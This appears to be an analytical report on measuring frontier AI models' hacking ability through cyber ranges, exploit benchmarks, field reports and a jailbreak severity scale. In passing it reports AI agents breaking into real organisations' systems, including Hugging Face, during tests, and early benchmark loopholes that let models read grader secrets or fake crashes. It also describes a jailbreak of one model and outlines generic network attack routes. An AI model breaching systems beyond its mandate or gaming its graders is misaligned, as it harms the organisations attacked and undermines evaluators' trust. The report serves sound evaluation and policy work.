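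The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that real attackers must also chain dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and cannot retry, it will complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. With a 98% chance per step, it will succeed 52% of the time. A model can therefore do very well on single tasks and still fail at most complete attacks, and a small improvement at each step can greatly increase how often it completes them.

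In an April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges set by the training company Hack The Box, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). They did about as well as 403 human teams on these one-step problems, but humans did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps.

No defenders monitor a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, so a model can try a thousand passwords without consequences. In a company, the failed logins may alert a security team, which can disconnect the machine and undo hours of the attacker's work. If each of 32 steps had an independent 3% chance of raising an alarm that the defenders act on, they would stop 62% of attacks, even if the attacker made no technical mistakes.

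### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges test some of what CTFs leave out. AISI's experts build simulated networks in which the weaknesses form a chain, and the model starts with access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI gave the leading models up to 100 million tokens per run.

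Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten runs. The seven unfinished runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than half the range.

The later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished six of ten runs, while GPT-5.5 finished three. The earlier version of Mythos Preview also finished three, but the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

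AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The later version of the model completed the range in three of ten runs. Models first completed the seven-step range later than the 32-step one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

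AISI's CTF results partly agree with its range results. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest CTF tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site that relied on another outlet's account of AISI's report. If the second figure is for the April version of Mythos Preview, the two models had similar CTF scores and each finished three of ten runs of The Last Ones. This is only weak evidence that CTF scores predict range results, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

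These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network because they have no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more complete attacks.

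### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

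The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows networks, one each for corporate work, management and research. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that blocks malicious programs. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details for it. To succeed, the model must recover a scrambled copy of the research network's administrator password.

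| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median time.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the range, while GPT-6 Astra completed every one. Their scores on isolated tests suggested that Astra would do better, but not by this much. Sol had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and up to 87.2% on Cybench, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. One possible explanation is that a long attack has many steps, so a moderate gain on each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Another is that Sol lacked some skill that this network required.

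Twelve successes in twelve runs mean GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attacked the same one. A model that could break into only one in twenty such networks would still have a 5% chance of success if testers picked one at random and used it for every run.

An error in the router's settings also made the test easier. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models had in effect started inside the network, though without login details. The next version of the test will have one starting point outside the network and another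 inside.

The simulated company had automatic protection but no security team to investigate alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which would normally block many of the requests involved.

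*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, and might do better with a larger budget, a better harness or human help. The findings are a lower bound on how well the models can do against the network they faced, but not against the more secure network AISI had intended to build, because the router error may have let the models skip the hardest part.

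Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that many live networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. Help Net Security quotes him as saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

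### AgentCyberRange

A handful of ranges cannot represent the variety of real networks, and outsiders cannot run AISI's ranges. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a more varied, open benchmark and tests six AI systems on it, each a model paired with a harness.

The first part of AgentCyberRange consists of 15 real web applications, including WordPress, with 110 flaws in total. Of the flaws, 56 were publicly known, 18 were not, and the researchers planted the other 36 in places that a visitor reaches only by using the application. An AI system receives the application's address and has to find and exploit as many flaws as it can.

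The second part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 lie on an attack path, and the rest are decoys. A system receives the address of an entry point and tries to take over as much of the network as possible. Some networks also have antivirus software, honeypots (fake targets that reveal an intruder) or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

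The scoring makes unearned points harder to get than they are in a CTF. For one type of database flaw, a system must read a random string from the database through the correct page. On the company networks, it must leave a marker file on each machine it takes over.

| Model | Web flaws, average of three runs | Web flaws, found in any run | Network targets, average of three runs | Network targets, reached in any run |
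|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first, but its scores here were much lower than the 94.1% it achieved on Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' test. This is strong evidence that a CTF percentage does not carry over to a more realistic task. The ranking is less certain, because the network percentages imply 41 scored targets, which gives a score of 13% a standard error of about five points. The order of the four models between 11% and 15% therefore means little. Opus 4.7's network score also excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue.

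On the web applications, the systems failed mainly because they did not explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. When Liu and colleagues told the systems which pages had flaws, success rates rose by up to 22 percentage points. Also naming the type of flaw helped less. With both hints, GPT-5.5 exploited 33.0% of the flaws, about twice its score without them, which suggests that finding the flaws was a large part of the difficulty but not all of it.

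On the company networks, the systems spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and made poor use of what they had gained. In one network, the intended route was to break into Confluence, a program for internal company wikis, search the wiki for passwords to the company's code store, and read the source code there to find a flaw in another application. The systems took over the wiki but did not search it thoroughly, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, a harness made for this kind of work, failed in the same way.

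GPT-5.5 did complete long sequences of steps elsewhere. In another network, it broke into a reporting application, found an administrator's password in a database and used it to enter a second part of the network. From there it reached a third part but failed to get the last password it needed. A score based only on complete takeovers would count this run as a failure.

The systems also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which a security team could have used to stop them. Antivirus software was less of an obstacle, because the systems could rewrite a malicious file after the software deleted it.

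Each system had at most two hours per task, and at most 500 steps on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for Zero Energy, so GPT-5.5 might have done considerably better with more time. The results are also from June 2026, before either version of Astra came out.

*RangeFactory* (2026) also found that leading systems were substantially better at an early break-in than at continuing through several parts of a network. The paper describes an automatic method for combining single-flaw tasks into larger networks, which produced 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains.

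Few of these tests include a defender who fights back throughout the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an approach that sets an attacking AI agent against a defending one. The attacker gets an entry address but no network map or passwords.

### Field reports on Mythos Preview

Software in everyday use provides another check. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported in 2026. These organisations had used Mythos Preview to search their own software as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. They reported 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The May figure was likely to grow because vulnerabilities can take time to enter the public record.

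The rise coincided with the model's release, but spending also surged because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on the search and found flaws at the same rate per dollar, they would have reached the May figure even if Mythos Preview were no better than its predecessors. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much the model improved vulnerability discovery on a fixed budget. It is much more confident that the model improved exploit development, where Epoch AI's hacking index put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend.

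Companies that used Mythos Preview were mostly impressed. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said it was better than earlier models. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks, but that claim also covers OpenAI's models, so the result can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone. All these companies were Anthropic's partners, and Epoch AI's summary of their reports mentions no comparison with an older model on the same budget.

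Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

This case is closer to a controlled comparison, because other AI tools had reportedly searched curl's code before. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, which makes it rather like a saturated benchmark. If only one or two findable flaws remained, even a far better model could have found only those. The result suggests that older tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, which may not be true of less thoroughly checked software.

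XBOW, a company that automates penetration testing, compared Mythos Preview with older models on its own benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Its lead largely disappeared once XBOW took cost into account. A system based on GPT-5.5 that ran longer often did as well or better for less money.

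XBOW also found that removing access to the running system often lowered performance more than removing the source code did, even on tests where the flaw was entirely in the code. Some flaws exist only because of how an organisation has configured or combined its software, and a test that supplies only source code cannot measure a model's ability to find them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later compared models on real targets. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. At the same price per token, its successful runs were substantially cheaper. This is better evidence of a practical improvement than a rise in reported vulnerabilities, because the older model also searched for flaws.

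### From one skill to finished work

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something similar could happen in security. If a model finds flaws three times as fast but people still have to confirm and repair each one, the number of repaired flaws may rise much less.

An attacker may face fewer such bottlenecks. On Zero Energy, the models did every step themselves, without waiting for anyone's approval. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' real systems, which is direct evidence that hacking skill can carry over from tests to real targets.

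Criminals have also begun to use AI in attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC said these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

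A low success rate on difficult ranges is only partly reassuring. Suppose a model can break into one company network in a hundred, and each attempt costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. An attacker who tried 1,000 companies would expect to get into ten, at about $16,800 each. For a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into, the weakest networks matter more than the average one, but a spy who wants one company's research has to get past that company's defences.

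### A trial with a fixed budget

A strong CTF score is good evidence that a model has some of the skills an attack requires. It makes success on a small, weakly defended network more plausible, as the results on The Last Ones suggest. But it does not give the probability of success, and even the range results do not show how a model would perform against a security team that responds. A higher count of flaws found in real systems could reflect a better model or a larger search.

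A controlled trial could settle the question about vulnerability discovery. Researchers would choose, say, 40 programs at random from those whose owners agreed to take part, because a company may prefer to publicise the programs where a model did well. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would then search identical copies of each program, with the same harness and budget. Security experts would check whether each reported flaw was real and how serious it was, without knowing which model had reported it.

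The main result would be the number of confirmed serious flaws per dollar. Researchers would also record how many hours the experts spent on false alarms, because Epoch AI suspects that much of Mythos Preview's advantage comes from raising fewer of them. If the two models found about the same number of serious flaws, the surge in spring 2026 would probably be due mostly to spending. If Mythos Preview found twice as many, the surge would more likely be due to a better model.

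The trial would need to find enough flaws to distinguish these outcomes. If Opus 4.6 found 20 and Mythos Preview 40, and the counts were independent, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. With counts of five and ten, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

The result would also depend on whether the models are given equal money or equal tokens. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, and at that price Opus 4.6 would get five times as many tokens for the same money. A comparison at equal cost would show which model a company should buy. Researchers could add a second comparison at equal tokens to see which model gets more done with the same number of them.

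A similar trial could test attacks on defended networks. The researchers would build copies of several real company networks, each defended by a security team that did not know when an attack would begin. An older and a newer model would attack every network with the same budget, and the researchers would measure the share of attacks that reached their goal before the team stopped them. Attacking ten different networks once each would show more about how well a model's skill carries over than attacking one network ten times.

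## What evaluators do to make scores more meaningful

Controlled trials on real systems are slow and expensive, so evaluators have mostly tried to build better benchmarks. Since spring 2026 they have released hacking tests that give credit for partial progress, cover more security flaws, use real products as targets or keep their tasks secret. These changes fix some of the older tests' faults but usually have drawbacks.

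### Credit for partial progress

A pass/fail score for taking over a program gives zero both to a model that never reached the faulty code and to one that was a single step from succeeding. A test such as CyberGym, which counts a crash as success, gives full credit to a model that can do no more than cause a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides the exploitation of each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers.

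In the lowest tier, the model only has to run the faulty code. In the next, it must make the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It then has to gain access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, and after that to memory outside it. In the top tier, it takes control of the program and runs its own code. The model can read the V8 developers' fix, so the benchmark tests exploit development, not vulnerability discovery.

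A program checks every step, without an AI judge. For example, to test whether the model can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader hides a random number there, and the model's code must return it. The model has to succeed three times, with a new number and location each time, so it can't pass by reusing an address that worked once. Lee and Brumley also closed two loopholes in early versions that let a model read the grader's secrets from a file or fake a crash.

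The table covers five of the nine models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each one took to each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Crash or other misbehaviour | Memory inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
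| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

If only the last stage counted, all eight publicly available models would tie at zero. If a crash counted as success, Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, which would hide most of the difference between them. The middle columns show that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually got stuck at the sandbox, while Haiku 4.5 rarely caused a crash.

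Brumley presented average scores of 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5 at a trade fair in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. The magazine describes these runs as including occasional human hints, but in the paper the "nudges" are automatic reminders to submit what the model has, concentrate on one goal as time runs out, or continue if it stops early.

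The magazine also reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Those are the paper's counts for the second-highest tier, so the magazine may have confused the tiers. Brumley told the magazine that Mythos Preview could exploit a known Chrome flaw about half the time. The paper reports that it exploited 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%, with three attempts at each. Typically, two of the three attempts succeeded on those 18 flaws, so its success rate per attempt was probably closer to 30%.

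An average out of 16 also counts every step equally, although the last steps take longest. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had access to memory inside the sandbox by its 60th turn (a turn is one round of thinking and one action) but didn't run its own code until somewhere between turns 110 and 200. *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, a November 2026 paper that uses the same tiers, instead reports the share of runs that reached one of the top two tiers. According to the Stanford AI Lab, BountyBench records the dollar value of a model's results as well as its successes and failures.

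Brumley warned against extrapolating from the results. Chrome is a very sophisticated program that experts have audited for years, and he said a model would not necessarily do equally well against a web application. Bugcrowd, the security company where he is chief AI officer, also offers environments for training models on such tasks, so it benefits if developers care about the score.

The reminders affected models differently. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained access to memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained it on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Lee and Brumley therefore use the runs without reminders as their main result.

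At the paper's average costs, the full study's 2,337 attempts came to about $108,000, more than half of it for Mythos Preview. Even so, the benchmark lasted only four months before GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September. Partial credit helps distinguish models that are still far from the top score, but it does not make that score harder to reach.

### More flaws in more programs

A benchmark can also become more informative by covering more software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as video converters, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack. It must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code without permission. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the intended flaw.

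Academics designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview.

| Result, out of 898 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured the flag | 226 | 210 |
| Used the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| Still succeeded with standard defences switched on | 45 | 21 |

On the official measure in the second row, Mythos Preview leads by 4.1 percentage points. That gap would be well within the margin of error on a test of 40 tasks, but on 898 tasks it is 2.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. A paired comparison, which counts only the flaws that one model exploited and the other did not (66 for Mythos Preview and 29 for GPT-5.5), puts the gap at 3.8 standard errors.

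But this lead depends on the judge, because the models captured almost the same number of flags. Many of GPT-5.5's captures exploited a different flaw from the one in the task. These count as failures here, although they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

Experts checked 58 of the judges' verdicts and found no mistakes by the OpenAI-based judge. The Anthropic-based judge made two, accepting two of the 28 exploits that used the wrong flaw. Only the Anthropic-based judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs. At a rate of two errors in 58 verdicts, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be undeserved, far too few to account for its lead of 37.

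The number of solvable tasks is uncertain because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every flaw. All their experiments together solved 239 tasks, or 27%, so at least that many are solvable. The creators privately told Epoch AI that they estimated 60% to 70% were solvable, which would be about 540 to 630 tasks. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved 25% to 29% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks. One advantage of not having complete solutions is that models can't find them online or learn them in training.

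The time limit lowered the scores too. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks. When it had six hours instead of two, its number of successes was still rising at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. At GPT-5.5's average cost of $34.55 per task, one attempt at every task would cost about $31,000. Wang and colleagues' paper on CyberGym, which has 1,507 simpler tasks, reports that its creators spent more than $40,000 on model fees in 2025 and used 1,000 hours on specialised chips.

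### Real systems without planted flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from known flaws, so a model may have seen the solution or parts of it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a benchmark that instead uses current products, such as phones, routers and databases. Nobody plants a weakness or tells the model where to look. In one challenge, the model has to get a file from a phone, starting from an app with no special permissions. The starting point, tools and goal are the same for every model, and a hidden flag shows whether it succeeded.

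Here, unlike in ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows how hard the task is or whether it is possible. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from factors such as how strong the defences are, how thoroughly others have searched the product for flaws and how many steps an attack will probably need. It then labels the task easy, medium, hard or elite, and compares the label with the models' results. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, leading AI companies had used its earlier rating system for 18 months.

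Comparing the difficulty estimates with models' results only partly validates them. If every model fails a "medium" challenge, the models may be weak, the label may be wrong, or the challenge may be impossible to solve. Irregular therefore draws conclusions only from the whole set of challenges.

FrontierCyber also gives partial credit. For example, a web browser should not be able to detect which other apps are on a phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw in the browser's protections. Experts have to interpret the less clear cases, so FrontierCyber's scores depend more on judgement than ExploitBench's do.

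While the test is in use, manufacturers repair some flaws in the products and researchers publish others. Irregular therefore ties each result to a "snapshot", a dated record of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Even the same snapshot can get easier, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September. Irregular says that results are comparable only if the models were tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

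Suppose one model scores 30% in June and a newer one scores 45% in September. If the older model would score 40% in September, only five of the 15 points reflect a better model. To find out, Irregular would have to run the older model again, which costs money and is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

Other researchers would find the results hard to reproduce because they would need the same phones and equipment, and the manufacturer may fix a flaw once Irregular has reported it. Irregular's launch announcement gives no scores. It says that models solved some challenges, made partial progress on others and found previously unknown flaws, and that newer generations did measurably better. Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios noted, so it depends commercially on companies whose models it tests.

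### Private tasks

Evaluators can protect against memorisation more cheaply by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private web applications. The model sees neither the source code nor any hints. Each application has four stages, and the model must prove that it completed all of them. The update of 25 November 2026 counts the better of a first attempt and a retry. Claude Opus 5 led it with 22 applications, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each.

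The low scores leave room for improvement, but 100 tasks are too few to rank the models precisely. The fifth-placed model solved 12, ten points behind the leader, which is slightly less than the 10.3 needed for statistical significance if the scores are independent. The top five therefore show stagnation rather than saturation. They differ more clearly in cost, as Opus 5 cost $41.97 per solved application and DeepSeek $1.59.

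The best score on the site also understates what current models could achieve. BB Arena leaves 11 of its 31 configurations out of the ranking because they refused to work on more than ten applications. Some models that didn't refuse may have given up early. GPT-6 Sol solved five applications and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, but GPT-6 Sol used little more than a third as much text. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 similarly solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 because it often decided quickly that a flaw was not exploitable.

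BB Arena's operator says that models cannot have trained on its private tasks, but it also sells similar applications as training material and advertises them at the top of the ranking. Even if it never sells a test task, a customer's model could learn how the operator designs its puzzles and gain an advantage over rivals. A public list of the developers that have bought training material would help readers judge the scores.

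Keeping tasks secret has other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the tasks for errors like those in FrontierMath. Testing a commercial model also sends whatever task material the model is given to its developer's servers. And there is no good evidence that secrecy delays saturation.

### Reporting and upkeep

Some improvements require no new tasks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that rankings show confidence intervals and the spread among the best models, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress. Publishing each model's result on each task helps even more, because it allows paired comparisons. Stanford researchers have posted these results online for the Cybench study by Zhang and colleagues.

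Testers also need to disclose the limit at which they stop a run, because the type of limit can favour one model over another. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.4 averaged 444 model calls per task and Opus 4.7 only 54, partly because Opus gave up early. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises models whose servers are slow that day and that a spending limit penalises expensive ones. They allow every model 300 turns instead. This isn't perfectly equal either, since some models write about three times as much per turn as others.

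A transcript, or log of a run, lets others check how a model earned its points, as the CTF-Abacus study did. ExploitBench uses a program to search all transcripts for eleven kinds of problem, such as refusals or attempts to tamper with the grader. Lee and Brumley then read a sample. They have published the transcripts for the public models, so others can repeat the check, but not those for Mythos Preview, whose result matters most.

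Before testers run any model, they can check that every task has a solution. The UK's AI Security Institute encourages this in Inspect Cyber, its free software for building hacking tests. The check would catch some of the impossible tasks that lowered the highest possible scores on older benchmarks, but it requires someone to solve every task, which ExploitGym reports was too difficult.

Tasks also need maintenance. A test that relies on outside software may behave differently a year later if that software has changed. Lee and Brumley had seen this in CyberGym, so they froze the version of every component in ExploitBench, which takes about 80 gigabytes of storage per flaw. But the longer a test stays the same, the more time developers have to train for it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates or hidden subsets that change over time.

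Evaluators can keep one set of tasks fixed to show the trend and add a new set every few months to help detect memorisation or over-training. A large drop in score on the new set is a sign of either problem, but the new tasks may also just be harder. To tell which, evaluators would need to run several older models on both sets, which adds to the cost.

Akhtar and colleagues also want creators to decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a benchmark. For example, a rule could remove a test from headline comparisons once the five best models are statistically indistinguishable and above 90% of the estimated ceiling. Setting the rule in advance prevents developers from defending or dismissing a test based on how their own models score. Creators must still estimate the ceiling honestly, and retiring a test interrupts the record of progress unless some models take both the old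 test and its successor.

### Outside testers and their limits

Even when tests improve, developers who run them have an interest in the result. Independent testers can reduce this problem, but they usually rely on the developer for access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to examine a new model, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't run large tests before release.

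Short testing periods make hacking ability especially hard to evaluate. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range took a median of 42.6 hours. A tester with three days could complete only one run of that length, unless the developer allowed several at once.

Safeguards also make models harder to evaluate, as in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench tests. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it fell back to Opus 4.8 every time.

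Costs are rising as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, a 40-task test would cost $2 million to $4 million for the flaws alone, and each flaw would lose its value for the test once it became public.

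Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because developers grant access voluntarily. He thinks this leads to short deadlines and limited access. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents had just caused such harm by breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. Earlier testing would give outsiders more time, but developers would have to share models that are still changing, and the results might not apply to the final version.

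### A shared scale for safeguard failures

Testers also need a way to compare failures of a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found one for Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5 had (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The companies and the government had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity.

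Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale contains no set of tasks, although Axios called it a standardised benchmark. After restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic published an early draft with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily an attacker could discover it. They combine the four scores into a level, which they may then raise but not lower.

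A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a security flaw from 2021. That would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but every security scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak would be level 0.

The scale is therefore only as reliable as the evidence on what other models can do, and it shares the weaknesses of hacking benchmarks. It also depends on the assessors' judgement, which the partners could test by having several people rate the same jailbreaks independently and comparing their scores, as Bean and colleagues did for their review of benchmarks.

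### The classified US benchmark

The US government is building its own test of AI models' hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to create this "classified benchmarking process", which also determines which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency sets that threshold. Developers of covered models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

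On 3 August, the White House said that the framework was finished and had met its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A month later, federal agencies were sued over the secrecy, according to Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The organisation Protect Democracy has criticised the framework, and one allegation is that it could hide manipulation and corruption.

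Thirty days is much more than some independent testers get. A government can also use flaws that it could never publish, and a classified test is hard to train for. But nobody outside the government can check a secret test for errors. If the threshold is wrong, a dangerous model could avoid the review, or a harmless one could face delays.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's results entirely on faith in institutions. The government could provide some verifiable evidence without revealing the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps its ranges private but publishes success rates, costs and known faults, including the router error in Zero Energy. The US agencies could do the same and let cleared experts from outside the government review the tasks.
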